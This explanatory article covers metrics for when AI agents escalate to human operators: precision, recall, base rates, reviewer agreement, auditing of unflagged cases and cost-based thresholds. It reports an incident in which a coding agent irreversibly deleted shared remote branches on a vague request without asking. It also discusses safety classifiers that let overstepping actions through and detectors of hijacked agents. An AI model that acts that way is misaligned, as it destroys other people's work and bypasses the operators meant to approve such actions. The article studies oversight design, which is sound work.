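# Metrics for warranted and timely escalation by AI systems to human operators

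## What an escalation is and how its successes and errors are counted

An AI system escalates when it passes a decision, question or warning to a person instead of acting alone or staying silent. Each instance is a flag, and the person who receives it is the operator. The operator might be a clinician reading an alert about a deteriorating patient, a remote assistant helping a stuck robotaxi, or a developer whose coding agent requests permission to run a command. A system that escalates too little lets its mistakes through, and one that escalates too much hands back the work it was meant to take over. Escalation metrics measure how well a system avoids both failures and whether it escalates early enough for the operator's response to help.

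Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that illustrates the choice involved. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a code base, stored either on the developer's own machine (local branches) or on a server shared with colleagues (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. But the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

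A good system would have listed the branches without asking, since listing changes nothing, but before deleting any it would have asked once whether the user meant the shared branches too. The user could answer in a few seconds, while a wrong guess could destroy other people's work. Asking separately about each of forty branches would have been a different error. OpenAI (2025) gives a very similar example in its published guidelines for model behaviour, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic describes both errors: needless check-ins on simple tasks, and actions that cause severe or irreversible harm. It also advises raising a concern before starting a task, because a half-finished job can do more damage than one never begun.

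The agent in the incident made an escalation decision even though it sent no message. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an agent takes contains an implicit choice not to ask. This makes escalation awkward to measure because, unlike flags, most decisions not to ask leave no record.

### Four kinds of flag

Flags differ in what they ask of the operator.

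- An alert means "look at this". The system has noticed something and leaves the response to the operator.
- A question means "tell me what is missing". The system could carry on if it had a fact or a preference that only the operator can supply.
- An approval request means "may I do this?" The system has chosen an action and waits for permission.
- A handoff means "take over". The system stops working on the case, or on part of it, and the operator continues.

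In *Introducing ambient agents* (2025), Harrison Chase of LangChain draws nearly the same distinctions for an email assistant. The assistant notifies the user of a document awaiting signature, which it has no power to sign. It asks whether the user wants to attend a conference, and it submits a drafted email for review before sending it. Chase's list does not include handoff, which is more typical of customer service and driving. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives an example of an approval request with money at stake, in which an expense agent finds that a company is overspending on software and should get a person's agreement before it cancels any subscriptions.

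In coding, questions seem to outnumber approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped work in 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%.

The meaning of an operator's answer also depends on the kind of flag, so comparing acceptance figures across fields can mislead. A nurse who accepts an alert agrees that something is wrong and acts on it. Approving a permission request instead dismisses the concern that prompted it, because the developer decides that nothing is wrong and lets the action proceed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure that should be compared with the share of hospital alerts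 that are dismissed.

### From case to outcome

A flag helps only if a whole chain of events holds together, and each link can fail in its own way.

1. A case arises. The system may lack the information that would reveal it. An agent that mistakes a shared branch for its own has no reason to hesitate.
2. The system judges the case. It can have the right facts and weigh them badly. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and dangerous, and examined the dangerous ones that it let through. In most of them the classifier had recognised the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.
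3. The system raises or withholds a flag. Even a sound estimate of risk leads to silence if the threshold, the level at which the system switches from acting to escalating, is in the wrong place.
4. The flag waits. Flags form a queue, and in the queueing model of *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, the expected wait grows without limit once flags arrive faster than operators can clear them. Designers also have to settle what happens if nobody answers. *SARC* treats the action as denied, on the grounds that letting it through would make the safeguard vanish exactly when operators are busiest.
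5. The operator notices. Chase first had agents send their flags through the messaging service Slack and found that a few unanswered ones soon became a backlog. Frequent flags can also wear down attention, an effect known as alert fatigue.
6. The operator decides. A person who arrives in the middle of a task needs to know what the task was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a handoff should contain: the original goal word for word, the progress and failed attempts so far, the reason for escalating, a saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step labelled as a suggestion.
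7. The operator acts. Effort varies here more than designers tend to assume. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers supervised an AI system and took over chats that it could not finish. When the flag reported a frustrated customer, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than they did after other flags.
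8. An outcome follows. The right action can still come too late, which is why lead time, the margin between a flag and the last useful moment to act on it, needs a measure of its own.

A hospital could get no benefit from an excellent alerting model because its flags go to a screen that nobody watches. The standard error rates would not reflect this, because they cover only the first three links.

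### Counting successes and errors

Counting is simple for those three links because each case either needed a person or did not, and the system either flagged it or did not.

| | Case needed a person | Case did not need a person |
|---|---|---|
| System flagged it | Warranted flag | Unnecessary flag |
| System did not flag it | Missed escalation | Rightly left alone |

A flag is warranted if it merited a person's attention given what the system could know at the time. Even if the user in the branch incident had wanted the remote branches deleted, asking first would still have been warranted. People often disagree about which column a case belongs in, but the definitions below work the same way whichever they choose.

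- Precision is the share of flags that were warranted: warranted flags divided by all flags.
- Recall is the share of cases needing a person that the system flagged: warranted flags divided by warranted flags plus missed escalations.
- The false-positive rate is the share of cases not needing a person that the system flagged anyway: unnecessary flags divided by everything in the right-hand column.
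- The false-negative rate is the share of cases needing a person that the system did not flag. It equals one minus recall.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of unnecessary flags, but they divide by different totals. A false-positive rate of 5% means that the system flags one in twenty of the cases it should have left alone. The share of flags that are unnecessary can be far higher than 5%.

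Neither precision nor recall means much without the other. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before running any command or changing any file, so its recall and false-positive rate for those actions are both 100%. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, defines precision as the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap in the task, and recall as the share of the gaps that its questions cover. An agent that asks fifty questions per task may cover every gap, but its precision falls close to zero.

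Anthropic has published error rates for a deployed system of this general kind, the classifier that stands in for a human approver in Claude Code's "auto mode". When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally tries another route, and the system calls a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. The
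second figure is much less certain because the sample is so small, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to about 30%. This imbalance in the data is typical, because dangerous cases are rarer and harder to collect than harmless ones.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts actions or sessions. Anthropic's 0.4% applies to single actions, and an agent may take hundreds of them in one session. If errors were independent, a session with 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block.

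### Why most flags can be unnecessary

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 need a person. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it flags 90 of the 100 cases that need a person and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The operator receives 585 flags, of which only 90, about 15%, are warranted.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% reduces the unnecessary flags to 99 and raises precision to about 48%. Improving recall helps far less. A system that caught all 100 cases at the original 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 17%. Cases that don't need an operator far outnumber those that do, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more unnecessary flags than correct ones.

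| System | Warranted flags | Unnecessary flags | Missed escalations | Precision | Cases judged correctly | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-positive rate | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% | 95.0% | 5.9% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% | 98.9% | 1.9% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | 99.0% | 0% |

The last row shows why overall accuracy is unreliable here. A system that never escalates classifies 99% of cases correctly, more than either of the others, but it is useless as a safeguard.

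Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that need a person. If *b* is the base rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then precision equals *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*). Recall is measured only on cases that need a person, and the false-positive rate only on cases that don't, so neither changes with the base rate as long as the cases within each group stay similar. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases needed a person, the first system in the table would have a precision of 67% without any change to its design.

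Test sets with a high share of failures inflate precision, usually by accident. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector of failed agent runs on data in which 87% of the runs had failed, and reports precision between 0.97 and 0.99. At one setting, the detector finds 63% of failures with a 10% false-positive rate. Precision at that setting would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed.

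The same arithmetic applies to detectors of hijacked agents, which an attacker has turned against their users. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detector, which would score a random hijacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or roughly twelve false alerts for each true one. That ratio implies that the detector was about four times as likely to flag a hijacked session as a clean one, but an analyst reviewing its alerts would still have spent most of the day on clean sessions. Precision also depended on the share of clean sessions that resembled attacks. Changing only that share moved precision between 0.039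 and 0.117.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that precision-based scores are a poor guide to performance in deployment when the test's designers chose the base rate. A buyer should ask for recall and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision from an estimate of their own base rate. A precision of 15% isn't necessarily bad, because six or seven reviews per real case is a small burden if each review takes ten seconds and a missed case means someone dies.

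### What the escalation rate leaves out

Companies most often report a simpler figure than any of these, the raw escalation rate, which is the share of all cases that the system passes to a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers it to contact centres as the "AI Handoff Rate", the percentage of contacts handled by AI agents that went on to human agents or other support. The rate is easy to calculate because nobody has to decide whether an escalation was warranted, and it is useful for planning staffing.

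The escalation rate cannot show how well a system performs, because it adds together the top row of the two-by-two table, combining correct and mistaken flags. The second system in the worked example flags 189 cases and catches 90 of the 100 that matter. A system that flagged 189 cases at random would have the same rate but catch only about two of them. The rate also changes with the number of difficult cases, even if the system stays the same. In a bad week with 300 difficult cases among the 10,000, the second system would flag 367, nearly double, with the same recall and false-positive rate, and a manager watching the dashboard might conclude that the system had got worse.

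Alibaba's chats show that a single rate can leave out a lot of detail. People eventually took control of 65% of the 11,069 chats that the AI system handled under supervision. Wang and colleagues grouped these takeovers by cause and compared each group with similar chats that human workers had handled from the start.

- In 44.1% of all the chats, the monitoring algorithm flagged a problem beyond the AI system's abilities. These chats took 19% longer than the human-only ones, but customer ratings and repeat contacts were statistically indistinguishable.
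- In 8.6%, the algorithm flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer. Ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points.
- In 12.3%, a worker stepped in before the algorithm raised anything. Ratings were 0.52 points lower.
- In the remaining 35%, nobody took over. Ratings were 0.86 points lower, though customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

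Technical flags would be the biggest target for a company trying to lower that 65% escalation rate, but people did best after those flags. The 35% of chats that were not escalated would count as successes on a dashboard, yet those customers were nearly as unhappy as the frustrated group. Wang and colleagues think the AI system's manner explains this better than any failure to solve the problem. That is plausible given the repeat contacts, but it doesn't establish how many of those chats a person should have joined. The escalation rate also depends on what counts as an escalation. It falls to 53% if chats in which a worker stepped in without a flag from the system are left out.

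An escalation rate that rises with task difficulty is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as would be expected if it had some sense of its own uncertainty. But a system that asks needless questions whenever a task looks long could show the same pattern, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

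Comparing escalation rates between systems does not help much. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation. At the same stated accuracy, some models escalated most decisions and others went ahead with most of them. Which habit suits a given job depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the value of a person's time.

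## Deciding which escalations were warranted

In the last section's worked example, we assumed that 100 of the 10,000 cases needed a person. In practice, someone has to label each case as needing a person or not, and precision and recall can be no more reliable than those labels. A label can be based on what happened afterwards, an expert's review of the record, or a written policy, or it can be set in advance by the designer of a test case.

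These sources can disagree about a single flag. Suppose the coding agent in the branch incident had stopped to ask whether the user meant the shared branches too, and the user had replied "yes, all of them". The question was unnecessary if judged by outcome, because nothing would have gone wrong without it. An engineer reading the log would probably still call it warranted. A company policy might require confirmation before anyone deletes from a shared server, or it might not mention branches at all. In a test case, the designer would have decided whether the agent should ask.

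### Four sources of labels

Outcomes are the easiest evidence to collect, because hospitals and companies already record many of them. But some harm takes time to appear. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent. Only 8% of the agent's workflows ended in a policy violation, yet 61% of the risky runs still contained a violation that nothing had stopped. The two percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them doesn't measure hidden harm. In one workflow, a promotional email had picked up internal pricing information and was about to go to an outside marketing platform. Flagging that email would have been warranted even though no harm had occurred yet.

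Judging escalations by outcomes also fails to separate serious cases from those where a person could help. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that the number of "true positives" does not show how many bad outcomes the alerts could have prevented. If a patient would have died whatever the doctors did, the alert counts as correct even though they could do nothing useful in response.

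Expert reviewers can take context into account, but they depend on what someone wrote down. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, which compares two ways of searching hospital records for harm, notes that hindsight can inflate the count of adverse events and incomplete documentation can lower it. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed 382 medication alerts from a Seoul emergency department. In six cases they could not tell whether the doctor had responded correctly, partly because the alert system did not collect doctors' reasons.

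A written policy makes labels more consistent. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested language models on whether an agent should act or ask. When a written rule settled the answer, three of the models reached 97% to 100% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases where the agent should act and on cases where it should ask). But a policy covers only the cases its writers thought of, and it may be wrong about those. If a rule requires approval for every file change, every approval request is warranted by definition, and precision is 100% even if the requests help very little.

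People do not always want the strict rule either. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 short scenarios, including 12 in which the agent proposed something the user had not asked for. A strict rule would have the agent check first in all 12, but most of the students would have let it go ahead in eight. Applying a policy can also require information about the agent's earlier steps. In tests by Cong and colleagues, an automated checker that saw only the agent's final action caught 9% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, while one that reconstructed those steps caught 96%.

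Constructed cases avoid much of this trouble. *HiL-Bench*, for example, removes information from tasks on purpose, so its designers know what an agent ought to ask about. When constructed cases fail, it is usually because the designer's answer is debatable. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of risk awareness in agents, dropped four samples during human labelling because the scenario contained no clear request and another four because more than one label was defensible. Pochampally wrote 24 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ only in the stakes or in whether the action could be undone, but a later check found that 13 pairs also differed in some other way. Removing disputed cases makes a test cleaner but also easier than deployment, where systems still have to deal with such cases.

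Constructed cases are best for comparing systems before release. They can't be used to measure how often difficult cases occur in real use, so measuring a deployed system's precision and recall requires expert review, guided by a clear policy where one exists. Outcomes such as complaints and accidents are most useful for deciding where to look for missed escalations.

### What the system could know

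Judging a flag by how things turned out can give the opposite answer from judging it by what the system could know at the time. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment using fictional cases. In one case, a trainee doctor sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case, and has a clot and deteriorates in the other.

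The trainee had the same information and made the same decision in both versions. But across six cases of this kind, 62 supervisors gave an average score of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The pass mark in the Netherlands, where the supervisors worked, is 6, so whether the average score was a pass depended on the patient's outcome.

Suppose an AI system had been monitoring the patient and could have suggested a test for a clot. If the evidence justified the test, staying silent was a missed escalation in both versions, but labeling by outcome would count it as one in only one version. If the system had flagged the case and the scan had come back clear, the same method would count a warranted flag as unnecessary.

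Experienced reviewers make this mistake too. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four written cases. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% of doctors told of a good outcome called the care adequate, as did 84% of those told nothing about the outcome, but only 44% of those told of a bad one. Doctors told of a bad outcome also put the chance of one at 32%, compared with 15% among those told nothing. Only the case describing excellent care showed no such effect. The bias therefore seems to be worst when the decision is open to criticism, which is also when a review matters most.

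The remedy is to show the reviewer only the record up to the moment of decision. This is easier for AI agents than for doctors, because an agent's log usually records what the agent had read and when. Hiding whether the system raised a flag also makes sense, since a reviewer who knows may be inclined to agree with the system's choice.

Whether an escalation was warranted depends on what the agent could easily have found out, as well as what it knew. A question is unnecessary if the agent could easily have looked up the answer, even if it was uncertain when it asked. An agent that deletes a file without opening the note beside it that says "do not delete" has missed an escalation, even though nothing it had read gave it a reason to stop.

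### Harm that never appears

Outcomes are most misleading when the operator's response prevents the predicted harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. A doctor sees a high-risk prediction and gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will count the prediction as a false alarm.

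The effect on the metrics can be large. In the example of 10,000 cases, the first system raised 90 warranted flags and 495 unnecessary ones, and missed 10 cases that needed a person. Suppose all 100 cases that needed a person would have ended in harm without one, and operators prevented the harm in 60 of the 90 that the system flagged. Labels based on outcomes would then count only 30 of the 585 flags as warranted, giving a precision of 5% instead of the true 15%. Measured recall would be 75% instead of 90%. If operators had prevented the harm in all 90 cases, measured precision and recall would both be zero.

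Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this distortion in simulations of a medical model whose true performance stayed constant. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 40% for observed recall and about 65% for observed precision. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

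Hospitals could get a clean comparison by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but those patients would go without the warning, which becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on it. Ansari and colleagues propose instead to estimate how much harm the extra treatment prevented and to correct the metrics for it. Their method recovered the true figures in simulations. With real patients, the method requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and how they fare, and nobody can verify that no factor is missing.

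Driving allows a more direct approach. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that after a trained operator takes over from one of Waymo's cars, the company simulates the next few seconds as if the car had stayed in control, to see whether a collision was likely. The short time span and detailed record of nearby cars help, whereas simulating a patient's next week would involve far more guesswork.

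For most AI agents, the practical way to decide whether a flag was warranted is to have reviewers judge it on the information available when the system raised it. This works even when an operator prevented the harm, because the judgment doesn't depend on whether harm followed.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who follow the same procedure can still disagree. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, shows how much more reviewers agree than they would by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

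*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected studies in which reviewers judged whether clinicians had been right to override medication alerts. In the studies that reported agreement between reviewers as kappa, it was between 0.79 and 0.97. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers rated the riskiness of 125 actions by coding agents, and kappa was only 0.52.

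The medication reviewers answered narrower questions, using criteria that research teams had written for each type of alert. The teams drew on published guidelines and revised the criteria until everyone accepted them. How risky an action seems depends much more on the reviewer's tolerance for risk. Turan's reviewers were language models told to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Because the assigned roles caused some of that disagreement, the agreement score of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much human engineers would agree.

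Agreement among human reviewers is not much higher, though. Pochampally's three students had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.54 when judging whether the agent should simply act. This fell to 0.44 when they also had to choose between asking for permission, asking for information and refusing.

Written instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts applied a safety protocol to the outputs of phone-operating agents, and their overall kappa had a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.85. Two annotators reached 0.90 on the policy-based cases of Cong and colleagues, who had already checked that each case had a clear answer.

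Criteria don't guarantee a high kappa. The clinicians who reviewed alerts for Park and colleagues also worked from criteria, yet their kappa was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded properly. The kappa for relevance may be low partly because only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant. Two reviewers who each picked out 7.3% at random would agree on 86% of alerts, so a kappa of 0.47 would mean that the clinicians agreed on about 93%. Kappa depends on how common each label is, much as precision depends on the base rate, so reports should always give it alongside the raw agreement and the share of cases given each label.

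Disagreement between reviewers limits what a metric can show. Each of Pochampally's students agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. If one system agrees with the majority on 82% and another on 85%, the difference may reflect disagreement among the reviewers more than a difference between the systems. Changing which student served as the reference moved one model's score by as much as 25 percentage points, but the ranking of the ten models barely changed. Labels from a small panel can therefore support a claim that one system is better than another, but they give little support to a claim that a system's recall is 90%.

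### Scoring when reviewers disagree

Evaluators usually settle disagreements between reviewers by majority vote, which treats a two-to-one vote as if it were unanimous. They can instead count each flag in proportion to the share of reviewers who call it warranted. Suppose a system raises three flags, and of three reviewers, all call the first warranted, two call the second warranted and none call the third warranted. Precision is 67% by majority vote, but (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or about 56%, by proportional counting. Recall is then the number of "warranted" votes for flagged cases divided by the number for all cases.

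If a system gives probabilities, or researchers run it several times on each case, the Brier score can compare its full distribution of responses with the reviewers' votes. Pochampally used it to measure the mean squared difference between how often a model chose each response and the share of students who voted for it. In a simplified example where the only choices are to ask or not ask, if two of three reviewers would ask, a model that asks in 80% of runs has a squared error of (0.80 − 0.67)², or about 0.02. A model that always asks scores 0.11, and one that never asks scores 0.44.

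Lower Brier scores are better, so the metric favours the model that sometimes acts without asking. This makes sense as a test of whether a model recognises a borderline case, but less so as a target for behaviour, because few people want an agent that decides at random whether to ask before deleting their files.

Some disagreements are about how serious a case is, and these call for severity tiers. Turan sorts actions into safe, needing approval and needing to be blocked. The penalty is 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for an unnecessary flag. Two systems that each miss 4 of 40 dangerous actions both have 90% recall, but the penalty is 20 points if all four missed actions needed approval and 200 if all four should have been blocked. The weights are a choice, and a team that can't agree on them can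 report recall separately for each tier.

Tiers also show how far apart annotators are when they disagree. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) rated agents' behaviour on scales from 0 to 3. On helpfulness, they gave identical scores 50% of the time and scores no more than one point apart 68% of the time. On the risk of the agent's actions, the figures were 91.5% and 91.7%. Disagreements about risk were rare, but nearly all were by two points or more, so treating neighbouring scores as equivalent would hardly have raised agreement.

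### Cases that nobody flagged

Operators usually see only the cases that a system flags. They can calculate its precision from those cases but not its recall, because a missed escalation looks like any other case that the system handled alone.

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, because doctors mostly do confirmatory tests on patients who screen positive. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer scan given to 500 people. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

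Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had biopsies, and the five missed cancers were all found in that tenth. If the rest are similar, people with normal scans have about 50 cancers in total, and by the same reasoning people with abnormal scans have about 67. On these estimates, the scan found about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

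Researchers call this correction the Begg and Greenes method. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the proportions among patients with a confirmed diagnosis to estimate the numbers among everyone else. It works only if, within each group, the people who were checked resemble those who weren't. For AI systems, a random sample of unflagged cases meets this condition by design, but cases found through complaints and accidents don't, because complaints and accidents reveal the worst unflagged cases and miss the less serious ones.

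Reviewers should also judge flagged and unflagged cases by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is, for both healthy and sick patients. A company would make this mistake if it had experts examine every flagged case but assumed that unflagged cases were fine unless someone complained.

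*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound basic design for medical records, which is to review every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. In the example of 10,000 cases, the system flagged 585, of which 90 were warranted. Suppose reviewers audit a random 500 of the 9,415 unflagged cases and find one that should have been escalated. That rate of 0.2% implies about 19 misses among all the unflagged cases, so estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 19), or 83%.

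That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and a slightly different audit result would have changed it a lot. One miss in 500 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1%, which would mean just over 100 misses. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 46% to about 99%.

| Misses found in 500 audited cases | Estimated misses among 9,415 | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
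|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 1 | 19 | 83% | 46% to 99% |
| 2 | 38 | 70% | 40% to 95% |
| 3 | 56 | 61% | 35% to 89% |

The system in this example missed ten cases. An audit of 500 would find none of them about 58% of the time, so the most likely result is an estimate of perfect recall for a system that misses one case in ten. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study with the same problem. It found no false negatives for a cervical cancer test and reported 100% recall after correction, but a single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

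Larger audits make the recall estimate more precise, but only slowly. With ten misses among the 9,415 cases, reviewers would need to check roughly 2,200 to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points, and more than half of the unflagged cases to estimate it to within 5.

Reviewer errors can distort the recall estimate even more than a small sample does. Tang and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers wrongly marked just 1% of harmless cases as needing a person, the audit of 500 would turn up about five false misses alongside the real one, and estimated recall would fall from 83% to 44%. An audit produces few apparent misses, so having a second person review each one independently takes little extra work.

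### Auditing the riskiest cases more heavily

Most unflagged cases are plainly harmless, so auditors who sample at random spend nearly all their time on them. In stratified sampling, auditors divide the unflagged cases into groups by estimated risk, review a larger share of the cases in the riskier groups, and weight the results to correct for the unequal sampling rates.

Suppose nine of the ten misses are among the 1,000 unflagged cases with the highest risk scores, and reviewers audit 250 of those and 250 of the other 8,415. Each miss they find in the riskier group counts as four misses in the estimate, and each one in the other group counts as about 34. If they find two in the riskier group and none in the other, they estimate eight misses and a recall of 92%. If they ignored the weights and treated the result as two misses in a random sample of 500, they would estimate 38 misses and a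 recall of 70%. Compared with a simple random sample of the same size, stratifying reduces the typical error in the estimated number of misses from about 13 to about 8.

A poor risk score wastes effort but does not bias the result. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which recommends the method for measuring how much harmful content platforms fail to catch, notes that a human still decides every label and the score only affects which items people review. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, sampling the riskier groups more heavily made estimates more precise when misses clustered there but made little difference otherwise. They suggest starting with a random pilot sample and switching to risk-based sampling only if the pilot indicates a worthwhile gain.

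The low-risk group remains a weak point. If reviewers check 250 of its 8,415 cases and find no misses, the group could still contain about 120, but standard formulas can show no uncertainty when the count is zero. An agent that failed to recognise a danger will probably have given the case a low risk score, so grouping cases by the agent's own scores would direct reviewers away from its most confident mistakes. Scores from a separate model, or simple facts such as whether the action was reversible, would be a better basis for the groups.

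## Setting the threshold for calling a human

An agent in the middle of a task has no label showing whether its case needs a person. At best, it has an estimate of how likely its next action is to be right, and somebody has to decide how low that estimate can go before the agent stops and asks. In principle, this threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be and how bad an interruption would be.

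### The basic rule

Call the cost of a wrong action c_w and the cost of a flag, which is mostly the operator's time, c_l. A right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking an operator who always answers correctly costs c_l. Asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake is four times as bad as a flag, the agent should flag whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is fifty times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected loss, as long as the agent's probabilities are accurate. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

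At the 98% threshold, an agent that is 95% sure still has to ask the operator, because acting would do as much harm on average as 2.5 flags. The operator will find that the agent was right 19 times out of 20.

The cost of a flag is easier to measure than the cost of a mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates it for content moderation by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of a mistake is often a matter of judgment, and it varies from one action to the next. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. It assumes that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. An expert should therefore check a prediction of a safe day if its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of a warm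 day if its chance of error exceeds 33%. Because the cost of a mistake depends on the action, a coding agent also needs different thresholds for listing branches and deleting them.

### When the operator can be wrong

Real operators make mistakes too. If the operator errs with probability e, and those errors do as much harm as the agent's, asking costs c_l + e × c_w. Asking is then cheaper when

p < 1 − e − c_l / c_w

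so the threshold falls by exactly e. With a cost ratio of 4 and an operator who errs 10% of the time, it drops from 75% to 65%. Take an agent that is 70% sure. Acting costs it the equivalent of 1.2 flags on average. Asking a perfect operator costs 1, but asking the fallible one costs 1.4, so the agent should go ahead. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one.

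| Cost of a mistake, in flags | Operator never errs | Errs 5% of the time | Errs 10% | Errs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| 50 | 98% | 93% | 88% | 73% |

As operators become less reliable, the agent should therefore decide more cases on its own, even though it has not become any better at the job. In a yes-or-no decision, its confidence in the likelier answer never falls below 50%, so at a cost ratio of 4 it should stop asking once operators err a quarter of the time.

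That conclusion is correct only if the agent must either act or ask. If the agent and the operator are both unreliable and the action is irreversible, the best choice may be to drop the action. A lower threshold also doesn't make up for worse operators. In the example of the agent that was 70% sure, the loss from the best option rose from the equivalent of 1 flag to 1.2, so a company that finds its operators making more errors should try to fix that before it lets the agent do more. The operators' error rate may also depend on the threshold, if a heavy load of flags makes them careless.

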